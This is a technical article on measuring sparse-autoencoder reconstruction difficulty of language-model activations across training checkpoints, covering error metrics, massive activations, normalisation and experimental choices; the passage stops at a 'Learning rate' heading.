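# How Hard Sparse Autoencoders Find It to Reconstruct a Language Model's Activations at Successive Training Checkpoints

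## What it means for a checkpoint to be hard to reconstruct

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds the internal activations of a larger network from a few entries of a learned dictionary. Researchers train SAEs on language models to split a model's internal state into parts that a person can recognise and name. They usually use a finished model, but several developers have published checkpoints saved during training, and SAEs can be trained on these too. Researchers can therefore ask whether a language model's activations get harder or easier for an SAE to rebuild as the model learns.

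### Activations, features and superposition

A language model is trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Each training step computes this loss on a batch of text and adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower it. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step.

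In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, every token has a vector, and each layer computes an output from that vector and adds it back. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) write this activation as $x^{(l,C,q,t)}$, for layer $l$, context $C$, token $q$ and training step $t$. If the text and layer stay the same and only $t$ changes, the same tokens produce a different set of vectors at each checkpoint.

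The individual numbers in such a vector are hard to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and that there is little reason to expect meaningful properties to line up with the coordinates of the residual stream. A likely cause is superposition. Elhage and colleagues (2022) hypothesized that a model stores more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a direction that represents some property of the text. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. The residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open model, has 512 dimensions, so if it stores thousands of features, their directions must overlap. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the others, but this interference does little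 harm as long as few features are active at once.

Researchers can also use that condition to undo the overlap. Suppose each activation is a sum $x = \sum_j a_j g_j$ of unknown feature directions $g_j$, with most of the coefficients $a_j$ equal to zero. Researchers can then search for a set of directions such that every activation is a weighted sum of only a few of them.

### The autoencoder

An SAE carries out this search by gradient descent. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the basic version has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

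$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$, which has $d$ entries, into a longer vector $z$ with $n$ entries. Each entry of $z$ corresponds to one latent, or dictionary item, so $n$ is the dictionary width. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction that latent $i$ contributes to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that keeps most entries of $z$ at zero. L0 is the average number of nonzero entries in $z$ per token.

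The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values in $z$, drives small positive ones to zero as well. Whoever trains the SAE chooses $\lambda$ and measures the resulting L0 afterwards. Because the penalty depends on the size of the active latents as well as their number, it also pulls every active latent below its proper value. The network can lower the penalty without making $z$ sparser by shrinking the values in $z$ and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. Cunningham and colleagues prevent this by normalising every decoder vector to length one. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) instead multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector.

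A TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is $k$ by construction. It is trained on squared error with no sparsity penalty. Gao and colleagues got lower error with TopK than with ReLU at equal L0.

JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold $\theta_i$, sets values below it to zero, and leaves values above it unchanged. Unlike with TopK, the number of active latents can vary between tokens.

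### Difficulty as a curve

Allowing more active latents lowers an SAE's reconstruction error, so an error figure means little without L0, the number of active latents. For a given dictionary width and training budget, one can train SAEs at a range of L0 values and plot the lowest error reached at each, which gives a sparsity–error curve. A checkpoint's reconstruction difficulty is the height of this curve, or how large L0 and the dictionary width must be to reach a chosen error.

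Here are two invented curves, for an early and a late checkpoint of the same model, with dictionaries of the same width. The error is the autoencoder's squared error divided by the squared error from always predicting the mean activation, so 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than predicting the mean.

| L0 | Error, early checkpoint | Error, late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
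| 32 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The early and late checkpoints' curves of error against L0 cross, so a ranking of which is harder to reconstruct holds only at a stated sparsity. At L0 = 32 the late checkpoint's activations are harder to reconstruct, at 64 the two are equally hard, and at 128 the early checkpoint's are harder. The ranking also reverses if we fix the error and compare the number of latents needed to reach it. An error of 0.30 takes 16 latents at the early checkpoint and about 40 at the late one, but an error of 0.20 takes 256 at the early checkpoint and only about 90 at the late one.

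Even when the curves for two checkpoints never cross, comparing SAEs trained with the same L1 penalty coefficient $\lambda$ can be misleading, because the two SAEs end up with different values of L0 and their errors are measured at different points on the curves. For example, Bayazit and colleagues used one penalty coefficient to train crosscoders (dictionaries shared between checkpoints) on different pairs of Pythia-1B checkpoints, and L0 ranged from 88 to 214.

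Width matters as much as L0. For SAEs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the error at convergence as a function of width $n$ and sparsity $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \log k \,-\, 0.017 \log n \,-\, 0.042 \log k \log n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \log k}$$

If the logarithms are natural and $k = 32$, a dictionary of 131,072 latents should leave an error of about 0.42, and one of 16.8 million latents about 0.30. The second term contributes 0.20 to both errors. It does not contain $n$, so under this fit a wider dictionary does not reduce it.

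The curve is uninformative at its extremes. As $k$ approaches the number of dimensions, reconstruction becomes trivial. Gao and colleagues also note that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation with a single active latent, by having an entry for every point in the space, and would reveal no structure. A fair comparison of checkpoints therefore uses the same moderate width, the same range of L0, the same type of SAE and the same number of training tokens. Even then, it measures only how hard the activations are for that type of SAE to reconstruct.

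Gao and colleagues set a precedent for treating difficulty as a property of the model under study. They found that, with $k$ held at 32, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error. Comparing checkpoints extends this question to a single model at different stages of training.

### Which checkpoints exist

Most of this work uses Pythia, a suite of language models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for studying training. They trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, once on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and once on a deduplicated copy of it. Within each version, all sizes trained on the same data in the same order. Each run has 154 checkpoints: step 0, the ten powers of two from 1 to 512, and every 1,000 steps from 1,000 to 143,000. Sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters also have runs with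 nine more random seeds, which help separate the effects of training from chance differences between runs.

Much of the learning happens in the small part of the run covered by the early power-of-two checkpoints. For Pythia-160M, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports a loss of 11.04 at step 2, 9.32 at step 64, 6.57 at step 512 and 4.71 at step 2,000. Guessing evenly among about 50,000 tokens would give a loss of about 10.8. A study that sampled checkpoints only every 10,000 steps would miss this drop. Even Pythia has only one saved checkpoint between steps 512 and 2,000, at step 1,000, although the loss falls by almost two units over that interval.

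Other suites save checkpoints at different points:

| Suite | Saved steps | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0, 1, 2, 4 … 512, then every 1,000 to 143,000 | 2.1 million |
| CRFM GPT-2 | every 10 to 100, every 50 to 2,000, every 100 to 20,000, every 1,000 to 400,000 | 0.5 million |
| OLMo (first release) | every 1,000 | 4.2 million (1B model) |
| OLMo 2 | at least every 1,000 | 2.1 million (1B), 4.2 million (7B) |
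| BLOOM (smaller models) | 1,000, 10,000, then every 100,000 to 600,000 | about 0.55 million |

Stanford CRFM (2021) trained five small and five medium GPT-2 models from different seeds and saved about 600 checkpoints of each. That is the densest early coverage after Pythia's first hundred steps. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) left out one seed because of a known fault in its medium-sized model, and found a single outlying checkpoint, step 256,000, in another medium run. Anyone who picked that checkpoint could mistake a local glitch for a trend. The same team ran Pythia in 32-bit precision because of a known problem with the 16-bit format used in its training.

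The first release of OLMo, a model family from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), included more than 500 checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, according to *OLMo* (2024). Each step covers 4.2 million tokens, so the first interval spans about as much text as Pythia's first 2,000 steps. OLMo 2 follows a similar schedule over runs of four to six trillion tokens, and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that the OLMo 2 7B model has no checkpoints before step 150. To fill part of the gap, Ai2 later retrained the 1B model from the same starting weights and saved it every 1,000 steps over the first 37,000. The model card, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, warns that this rerun is not identical to the official run, so splicing the two into one series would add a small break. For BLOOM, a multilingual model from the BigScience collaboration, *BLOOM LM* (2022) lists only eight intermediate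 checkpoints.

Step numbers from different suites aren't directly comparable because a step uses a different amount of text in each, so tokens are a better common scale. Each Pythia step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens, and the full run uses 299.9 billion. OLMo 2's checkpoint names include both steps and tokens, as in "stage1-step140000-tokens294B". The table's figure for BLOOM is inferred from the labels 550M, 6B and 55B that Bayazit and colleagues use, which fit steps 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

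Bayazit and colleagues' Pythia-1B labels also need checking, since they identify checkpoints by token count (128M, 1B, 4B and 286B). The first three are steps 64, 512 and 2,000, which come to 134 million, 1.07 billion and 4.19 billion tokens, and no other saved checkpoint is close to any of these counts. The 286B label refers to the final checkpoint, step 143,000, which has actually seen about 300 billion tokens. The paper states that it always includes the final checkpoint, and 143,000 steps at a rounded 2 million tokens each is exactly 286 billion. The same rounding gives 128 million for step 64. Without rounding, 286 billion tokens would fall near step 136,000, which is also a saved checkpoint.

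### Two opposed expectations

Reconstruction might be expected to get harder as training proceeds. A mature model can do more, so it should hold more features, and a dictionary of fixed width will miss more of them. The growth in ability is well documented. Bayazit and colleagues found that Pythia-1B went from near chance to above 90% on tests of subject–verb agreement between steps 64 and 2,000. Michaelov and colleagues found that models' predictions first follow the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of longer and longer sequences. Xu and colleagues tracked SAE latents through training and report that latents tied to one specific token are there from the start, while latents for broader concepts form gradually.

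A model that gains ability doesn't necessarily have a higher curve. L0 counts the features active on one token, and a model could double its number of features without using more of them at a time. Learning can also merge features. Bayazit and colleagues describe detectors for single languages in BLOOM early in training that are later replaced by shared ones, and one shared detector takes up less of a dictionary than several separate ones.

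The opposite could also be expected, that reconstruction gets easier as training gives the activations more structure. An SAE works only if activations are sums of a few recurring directions, and at step 0 the weights are random, so no training has pushed the activations toward that structure. Gao and colleagues remark that unstructured noise is much harder for an SAE to model. Bayazit and colleagues write that very early checkpoints "often resist sparse mapping", citing earlier work on fully random models, and add that partly trained models remain underexplored.

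This argument is also incomplete, because the text is not random even though the weights at step 0 are. Each token enters the residual stream as its own fixed vector, so every occurrence of "the" starts from the same point, and an SAE can use latents to represent common tokens before the model has learned anything. Xu and colleagues find token-specific latents at the first checkpoint, as one would expect. A very early checkpoint could therefore be easy to reconstruct simply because common tokens recur.

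Both effects may operate in the same run, so the curve could rise, fall, or change shape and cross itself as in the invented example. Varying the dictionary width helps separate them. If a late checkpoint is hard to reconstruct because it holds more features than the dictionary has room for, a wider dictionary should remove much of the error. Noise at an early checkpoint would behave more like the second term in the GPT-4 formula, and extra latents would do little to reduce the error it causes.

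## Measuring error and sparsity when the activations themselves change

The sparsity–error curves of two checkpoints are comparable only if error and L0 measure the same thing at both, and often they don't. As a language model trains, its activations change in length, mean, and spread around that mean. Each of these changes can shift error or L0 even when the SAE captures the same structure equally well.

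### Measures of reconstruction error

With $\bar{x}$ for the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over tokens, mean squared error and explained variance are

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

The unexplained share of variance is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the activations. Some papers divide the squared error by the number of dimensions when they report MSE, so published values may differ by a factor of several hundred for that reason alone.

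Cosine similarity and relative error are averages of a value computed for each token:

$$\mathrm{cos} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x\cdot\hat{x}}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert\hat{x}\rVert}\right] \qquad\qquad \mathrm{RE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}\right]$$

Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so a reconstruction that points in the same direction as the original but is half as long still scores a perfect 1. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, therefore also reports the L2 ratio, which compares the length of the reconstruction with that of the original.

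Suppose the activations change in one simple way and the SAE adapts perfectly, so that its reconstructions change along with them. The four measures then respond as follows:

| Measure | All activations multiplied by $c$ | A large constant vector added to all | One perfectly rebuilt direction gains variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | multiplied by $c^2$ | no change | no change |
| Explained variance | no change | no change | rises |
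| Cosine similarity | no change | rises | usually rises |
| Relative error | no change | falls | usually falls |

A single high-variance direction can reverse a comparison based on explained variance, even though that measure looks like the safest of the four. Suppose checkpoint A's activations have a variance of 10 and its SAE leaves a squared error of 2, while checkpoint B's activations have a variance of 100 and its SAE leaves an error of 10. Explained variance is then 80% for A and 90% for B. If 80 of B's 100 units of variance lie along one direction that its SAE reconstructs perfectly, and A has no such direction, B's SAE explains only 50% of the remaining variance, compared with 80% for A.

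| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 10 |
| Variance | 10 | 100 |
| Unexplained share | 20% | 10% |
| Variance outside the dominant direction | 10 | 20 |
| Unexplained share of that variance | 20% | 50% |

B is five times worse than A by raw error and twice as good by explained variance, but it is again worse than A when the dominant direction is excluded. Raw error is of little use here because its units change between checkpoints. The last row, which excludes the dominant direction, comes closest to measuring how well the SAE recovers features, because a single direction can hold very few features no matter how much variance it carries.

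The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* reports a real case of the first reversal, between two sizes of Pythia. With TopK SAEs at L0 = 8 in a middle layer, the squared error per token rose from 43.7 in the 70M model to 161.3 in the 410M model. The variance rose much more, from 227 to 4,131, so the unexplained share fell from 19% to 4%. In a second set of runs, cosine similarity fell from 0.856 to 0.809 and relative error rose from 0.51 to 0.57, so the larger model was harder to reconstruct by both measures.

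The SAEs in that log trained on only 10 million tokens, and in the second set only 12–15% of latents ever activated on the test text, so some of the gap may come from undertraining. When the author retrained the L0 = 32 SAEs on 100 million tokens, about 94% of latents activated, and the ranking of the two models reversed on the log's measure of how well the reconstructions preserve predictions.

### Very large activations inflate explained variance

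Many transformers develop a dominant direction like the one in the example. A few coordinates of the residual stream take values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, often on the first token or on delimiters such as full stops. These values, called massive activations, are nearly constant across inputs and steer attention towards particular tokens. Because variance depends on squared deviations from the mean, a few tokens with these activations can put almost all of it along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most.

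Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, split the unexplained share $U$ along this direction. If the top component holds a fraction $w$ of the variance, then

$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{top}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

In their SAEs, less than 0.3% of the total error lay along the top component, so $U_{\text{total}}$ was almost exactly $(1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$. With $w = 0.8$, as at checkpoint B, the standard figure understates the remaining error fivefold. They found larger factors in most Pythia models, using TopK SAEs with L0 = 64 and four latents per dimension in a middle layer:

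| Model | Variance along top component | Unexplained share, total | Unexplained share, rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 1.0% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.9% | 22.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.3% | 28.4% |

From the 70M model to the 1.4B model, the total error more than halves, while the error outside the top component doubles. Part of the doubling is expected, because 64 latents is a tighter limit in 2,048 dimensions than in 512.

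The same distortion arises within a single training run. Delisle and Tan found that the top component accounted for 92.4% of the variance at layer 6 of the trained Pythia-160M, but only about 4% in three randomly initialised copies. If an SAE reconstructed the top component perfectly and left 15% of the remaining variance unexplained, both before and after the language model was trained, its total unexplained share would fall from about 14% to 1.1%. This would look like a twelvefold improvement even though the SAE reconstructed the rest no better than before.

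Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues traced when these values appear in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025). They divided the largest coordinate in each layer by the median one, at checkpoints of nine Pythia models from 14M to 12B parameters. They found no outliers at step 0. In the middle layers, the ratio climbs roughly logarithmically and is still rising at step 143,000, where it reaches 2,350 in the 1.4B model. In the first few layers and the last one or two, it grows quickly, peaks within about 60,000 steps and then declines. This difference between layers is clearest in models with at least 410M parameters.

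If the variance share follows the same course as the ratio of largest to median coordinate, it raises explained variance by an amount that grows throughout training in the middle layers, and grows and then shrinks in the outer layers. Researchers could easily mistake either pattern for a change in reconstruction difficulty. Since the ratio is not the variance share, a study needs to measure the share directly at each checkpoint and layer.

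Leaving out the first token solves the problem in some models but not in Pythia. In GPT-2 it cuts the top component's share from 97% to 4%, but in Pythia-160M only from 92% to 88%. The length of the text passages matters more. Delisle and Tan tested a published SAE for Pythia-160M on 128-token passages and on 2,049-token passages made by joining texts. The unexplained share rose from 2.4% to 11.9%, while the error outside the top component fell slightly, from 19.4% to 17.8%. Two studies of the same checkpoint could therefore report unexplained shares that differ about fivefold because they divided their text into passages differently.

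### Near-parallel activations inflate cosine similarity

Activations at a given layer often share a large common vector, so that any two of them point in similar directions. Suppose each activation is $m + u$, where $m$ is the shared mean and $u$ is specific to the token. Suppose also that the $u$ vectors have equal length and are perpendicular to $m$ and to each other. Two random activations then have cosine similarity

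$$\rho = \frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2}$$

An SAE that outputs the mean activation $m$ for every token explains no variance, but its reconstructions have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{\rho}$ with the originals. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that the average cosine between random activations exceeded 0.85 at mid-depth in every model it covers, across five families. At $\rho = 0.85$, the cosine similarity from outputting the mean alone would be 0.92. Subtracting the mean from both vectors before taking the cosine removes this effect.

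In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split the cosine into a contribution from each coordinate and found that a handful of coordinates can produce most of the similarity. In Pythia-1.4B, the mean activation and the top principal component are almost parallel, with an absolute cosine of 0.949, which suggests that massive activations contribute to both distortions. All these figures describe finished models, so they do not show when during training the activations become near-parallel.

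A large mean also affects the SAE itself. Before training, latent $i$ receives the input $w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$, where $w_i$ is its encoder vector and $\mu$ the mean activation. If $w_i$ points away from a large $\mu$, the first term is so negative that no token can bring the sum above zero. The latent never activates, so it gets no gradient and starts out dead. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, derived the fraction of latents that start out dead in this way:

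$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\sigma$ is the vector of standard deviations of the coordinates, and $C$ is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 tokens. In the simplified picture above, $\rho = 0.85$ corresponds to $\gamma \approx 2.4$, which gives about 4% dead latents. At $\gamma = 15$, roughly the value for the protein model AlphaFold3, the formula gives 39%. TopK SAEs have more dead latents, because a latent that rises above zero may still never rank among the top $k$ on any token.

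Across 454 model-layer combinations, $\gamma$ predicted the initial death rate with rank correlations of 0.82 for latents stuck below zero and 0.89 for those never among the top $k$. Simon and colleagues managed to train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried, so the effect is probably modest for Pythia. But if $\gamma$ grows as the language model trains, an SAE of fixed width and budget may have fewer usable latents at late checkpoints. Subtracting the mean activation before training the SAE prevents this.

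### How growing activations weaken a sparsity penalty

In a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty, L0 depends on the scale of the activations. Multiply every activation by $c$, and suppose the SAE multiplies its latent values and biases by $c$ as well. The reconstruction becomes $c\hat{x}$, and the loss becomes

$$\lVert cx - c\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert cz\rVert_1 = c^2\left(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c}\lVert z\rVert_1\right)$$

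The factor $c^2$ does not affect which solution is best, so training on the enlarged activations with penalty weight $\lambda$ is equivalent to training on the original ones with weight $\lambda/c$. If activations triple in length between two checkpoints, the same $\lambda$ is effectively a third as strong at the later one. L0 goes up and the unexplained share goes down, even though the structure of the activations is the same.

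Suppose an activation is made of three perpendicular features with strengths 0.8, 1.5 and 4, the autoencoder has one latent for each, and $\lambda = 2$. The best value for each latent is the feature's strength minus $\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. The first latent is therefore off, the other two have values 0.5 and 3, and the reconstruction misses 14% of the activation's squared length. Doubling the activation turns on all three latents, with values 0.6, 2 and 7, and reduces the missing share to 4%.

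To get an L0 of 52 to 55, Delisle and Tan used a penalty weight of 1.2 for Pythia-160M, 3.2 for Pythia-1.4B and 6.4 for Pythia-6.9B. Activation scale may not be the only reason for the differences. The forum post *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* makes a similar argument about scale in GPT-2, where one weight gave very different sparsity from layer to layer.

A tanh penalty replaces $\lVert z\rVert_1$ with $\sum_i \tanh(s z_i)$, where $s$ is a constant. For small values it behaves like L1, but for large ones it levels off at 1, so it approximates a count of active latents and does less to shrink strong ones. It is more sensitive to scale than L1. After multiplication by $c$ the loss is

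$$c^2\left(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda}{c^2}\sum_i\tanh(s\,c\,z_i)\right)$$

For latents on the flat part of the curve, the effective weight falls as $\lambda/c^2$, so tripling the activations reduces it to a ninth of its original value instead of a third. Undoing the change requires multiplying $\lambda$ by $c^2$ and dividing $s$ by $c$.

TopK has no sparsity penalty whose relative strength could change between checkpoints. Scaling the activations changes neither which $k$ latents are largest nor the fraction of variance that the best solution leaves unexplained. Scale still affects training, because at a fixed learning rate the biases take longer to reach larger values. TopK is nevertheless the simplest choice for comparing checkpoints, since it also fixes L0.

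### Normalising the activations

The direct way to correct for a change of scale is to subtract each checkpoint's mean and divide by the root-mean-square distance from that mean, so that the variance is 1 at every checkpoint. This cancels the scale factor $c$ exactly and leaves explained variance unchanged.

Massive activations distort this normalization. Suppose a few tokens with huge activations raise the variance from 1 to 25 while ordinary tokens stay the same. Dividing by the root-mean-square distance from the mean then makes the ordinary activations five times shorter, so an L1 penalty acts on them as if $\lambda$ were five times larger. Late checkpoints would look harder to reconstruct for a reason unrelated to their features. Computing the scale after removing the top component, or using the median distance from the mean, avoids most of this problem.

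Another option is to normalise every token separately. Gao and colleagues subtract the average of each activation's coordinates and then scale the vector to length one, so tokens with huge activations count no more than others. For their GPT-2 SAE, Delisle and Tan found that the error outside the top component was 10.9 times the total figure in the original units, but only 1.03 times after normalisation. However, normalisation means the SAE no longer has to reconstruct the lengths of the activations, which may carry information.

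Filtering out tokens with huge activations works only if the test text is filtered too. A GPT-2 SAE trained without these tokens did about as well as a standard one on ordinary tokens, but its squared error on all tokens was 3.5 times the variance, far worse than predicting the mean. Whitening changes the task more, because it rescales the activations so that every direction has roughly equal variance. This gives low-variance directions the same weight as high-variance ones and removes differences in variance that researchers studying training may want to observe.

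Delisle and Tan propose subtracting the top component, training the SAE on the remainder, and adding the component back to the output. In the Pythia models, this lowered the remaining error by only 1–2%. Massive activations therefore distort the score much more than they damage the dictionary. For an existing SAE, it is enough to recompute the error without the top component.

### Measures based on the model's loss

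A small error in the wrong direction can disrupt a model's predictions more than a large one elsewhere. Researchers therefore also run the model with the reconstructions in place of the activations at one layer and record the new loss. Call the original loss $H$, the loss with reconstructions $H^*$, and the loss with zeros in place of the activations $H_0$. Then

$$\text{cross-entropy increase} = H^* - H \qquad\qquad \text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^*-H_0}{H-H_0}$$

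Loss recovered is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than replacing the activations with zeros. Definitions vary, so the formulas need checking before scores are compared. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a score of the same name that, as worded, equals one minus this quantity. The research log on Pythia sizes uses $2 - H^*/H$, which has no zero baseline.

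At step 0 the ratio is unreliable because its numerator and denominator are both close to zero. An untrained Pythia model's loss is close to that of guessing uniformly among its 50,304 outputs, $\ln(50{,}304) \approx 10.8$, and it stays near that value whether its activations are replaced with zeros or with anything else. If $H = 10.83$ and $H_0 = 10.84$, then $H^* = 10.83$ gives a score of 1 and $H^* = 10.85$ gives −1, although the difference between those two losses is well within noise. The denominator can also change sign. Pythia-160M's loss of 11.04 at step 2 is worse than that of uniform guessing, so zeroing its activations might improve its predictions. Heap and colleagues therefore regard the score as meaningful only for their trained models.

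In trained models, the ratio instead overstates reconstruction quality, because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues' largest GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2% on this measure, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. Replacing each activation with the mean instead of zeros gives a less extreme baseline, and one at which explained variance is also zero.

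The cross-entropy increase avoids the unstable ratio but is hard to compare between weak and strong models. At step 0 it is close to zero however bad the reconstruction, because the model has not yet learned to predict anything. As the model learns, the increase can grow just because the model's predictions have improved and a poor reconstruction can make them worse by a larger amount. The increase also tracks reconstruction error only loosely. In Delisle and Tan's experiments it was 0.18 in Pythia-70M and 0.11 in Pythia-1.4B, although the SAE for the larger model left twice as much variance unexplained outside the top component. Karvonen and colleagues warn that most of their benchmark's metrics are meant for comparing SAEs on the same model, and two checkpoints count as different models for this purpose.

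Checkpoints make the compute comparison easier, since one can look up which earlier checkpoint had a loss equal to $H^*$. If reconstructions raised Pythia-160M's loss at step 2,000 from 4.71 to 6.57, its level at step 512, they would cancel the gains from the last three quarters of training up to that point. By this measure, the same increase in loss is more serious late in training, because the loss is falling more slowly. An increase of 0.1 can then correspond to many thousands of steps, whereas early on it may correspond to a few dozen.

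### What to report at each checkpoint

A comparison should use the same text, passage length and treatment of the first token throughout, and measure errors in the original units of the activations. For each SAE on the sparsity–error curve, these numbers allow a reader to tell a change in difficulty from a change in scale, mean or spread:

| Quantity | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Variance, length of the mean, and share of variance along the top component | Shows how the activations themselves changed |
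| Dictionary width, training tokens, L0 and share of dead latents | Places the SAE on the curve and exposes undertraining |
| Mean squared error and total explained variance | Allows recalculation and comparison with other studies |
| Explained variance outside the top component | Serves as the main measure of reconstruction |
| Cosine similarity after subtracting the mean | Gives every token equal weight, whatever its length |
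| Model loss with original activations, reconstructions, the mean, and zeros | Gives the cross-entropy increase and shows whether a ratio is meaningful |

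## Training a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint

The most direct way to compare checkpoints is to train a separate SAE on the activations of each one, so that only the model's weights differ between runs. But almost every choice in the procedure can favour early or late checkpoints. Most published studies made these choices to follow features across checkpoints, and few report reconstruction error.

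### Checkpoints and layer

Checkpoints should be close together early in training, when activations change fastest, and further apart later. Xu and colleagues used every saved checkpoint of Pythia-410M up to step 23,000 and every fifth one after that, because features change more slowly late in training.

Training SAEs at that many checkpoints takes a lot of GPU time if each checkpoint needs a full sparsity–error curve. In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues, 2025), each SAE for a 1.8-billion-parameter English–Japanese model took about an hour to train on one A100 GPU. At that rate, 58 checkpoints with five values of L0 and three random seeds would take 870 hours, or 36 days. Twelve checkpoints would take about a week. For Pythia, a reasonable choice of twelve is steps 0, 16, 128, 512, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 143,000.

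The choice of layer affects what the SAE has to represent. In the trained 3.7-billion-parameter model, Inaba and colleagues found low-layer latents that each respond to unrelated tokens, such as English "on" and the Japanese word for Antarctica. High-layer latents tended to respond to stretches of several tokens, such as street addresses. The researchers attribute the mixing in low layers to the vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, three times the number of latents in their dictionaries. The vocabulary size alone could make a low layer hard to reconstruct throughout training, so a study needs at least one middle layer as well.

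### Text

Every checkpoint should process the same text, but that text may be more familiar to some checkpoints than to others. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how unfamiliar text affects an SAE. They trained a 25-million-parameter character-level model on short stories without typos, and trained SAEs on its layers, each with 4,096 latents and an L1 penalty. They then added typos to 50 held-out stories. As the share of misspelled words rose from zero to 100%, the number of different latents active at least once in a story rose almost linearly, by nearly 30% in layer 6. This number could rise without any change in L0, the average number of latents active per token. Reconstruction error also often rose as typos increased.

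The typos were new to both the language model and the SAE, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Training a new SAE at each checkpoint on the same kind of text removes the effect of text being new to the SAE, but text can still be new to the model. Pythia models are trained on their data in a fixed order, so only checkpoints after a certain step have been trained on a given passage from the Pile. If activations are easier to reconstruct on text the model has already been trained on, late checkpoints will look slightly easier to reconstruct than they are. Training on a passage once probably has a small effect, but researchers can avoid it by using text that none of the checkpoints were trained on. Xu and colleagues used the deduplicated Pile, which is the models' training data.

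The forum post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* cites evidence that the latents an SAE learns depend strongly on its training text. It also cites doubts about SAEs trained on the activations of untrained transformers, because these SAEs' single-token latents may describe the text more than the model. This risk is greatest at early checkpoints.

Inaba and colleagues used the first 64 tokens of Wikipedia articles, which contain many definitions and dates of birth. Models learn to use longer contexts as they train, but passages this short give them little chance to do so. Activations from late checkpoints would therefore lack features that depend on long contexts, which could make a real rise in reconstruction difficulty look smaller than it is. A better sample would include longer passages from several kinds of text.

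### Learning rate

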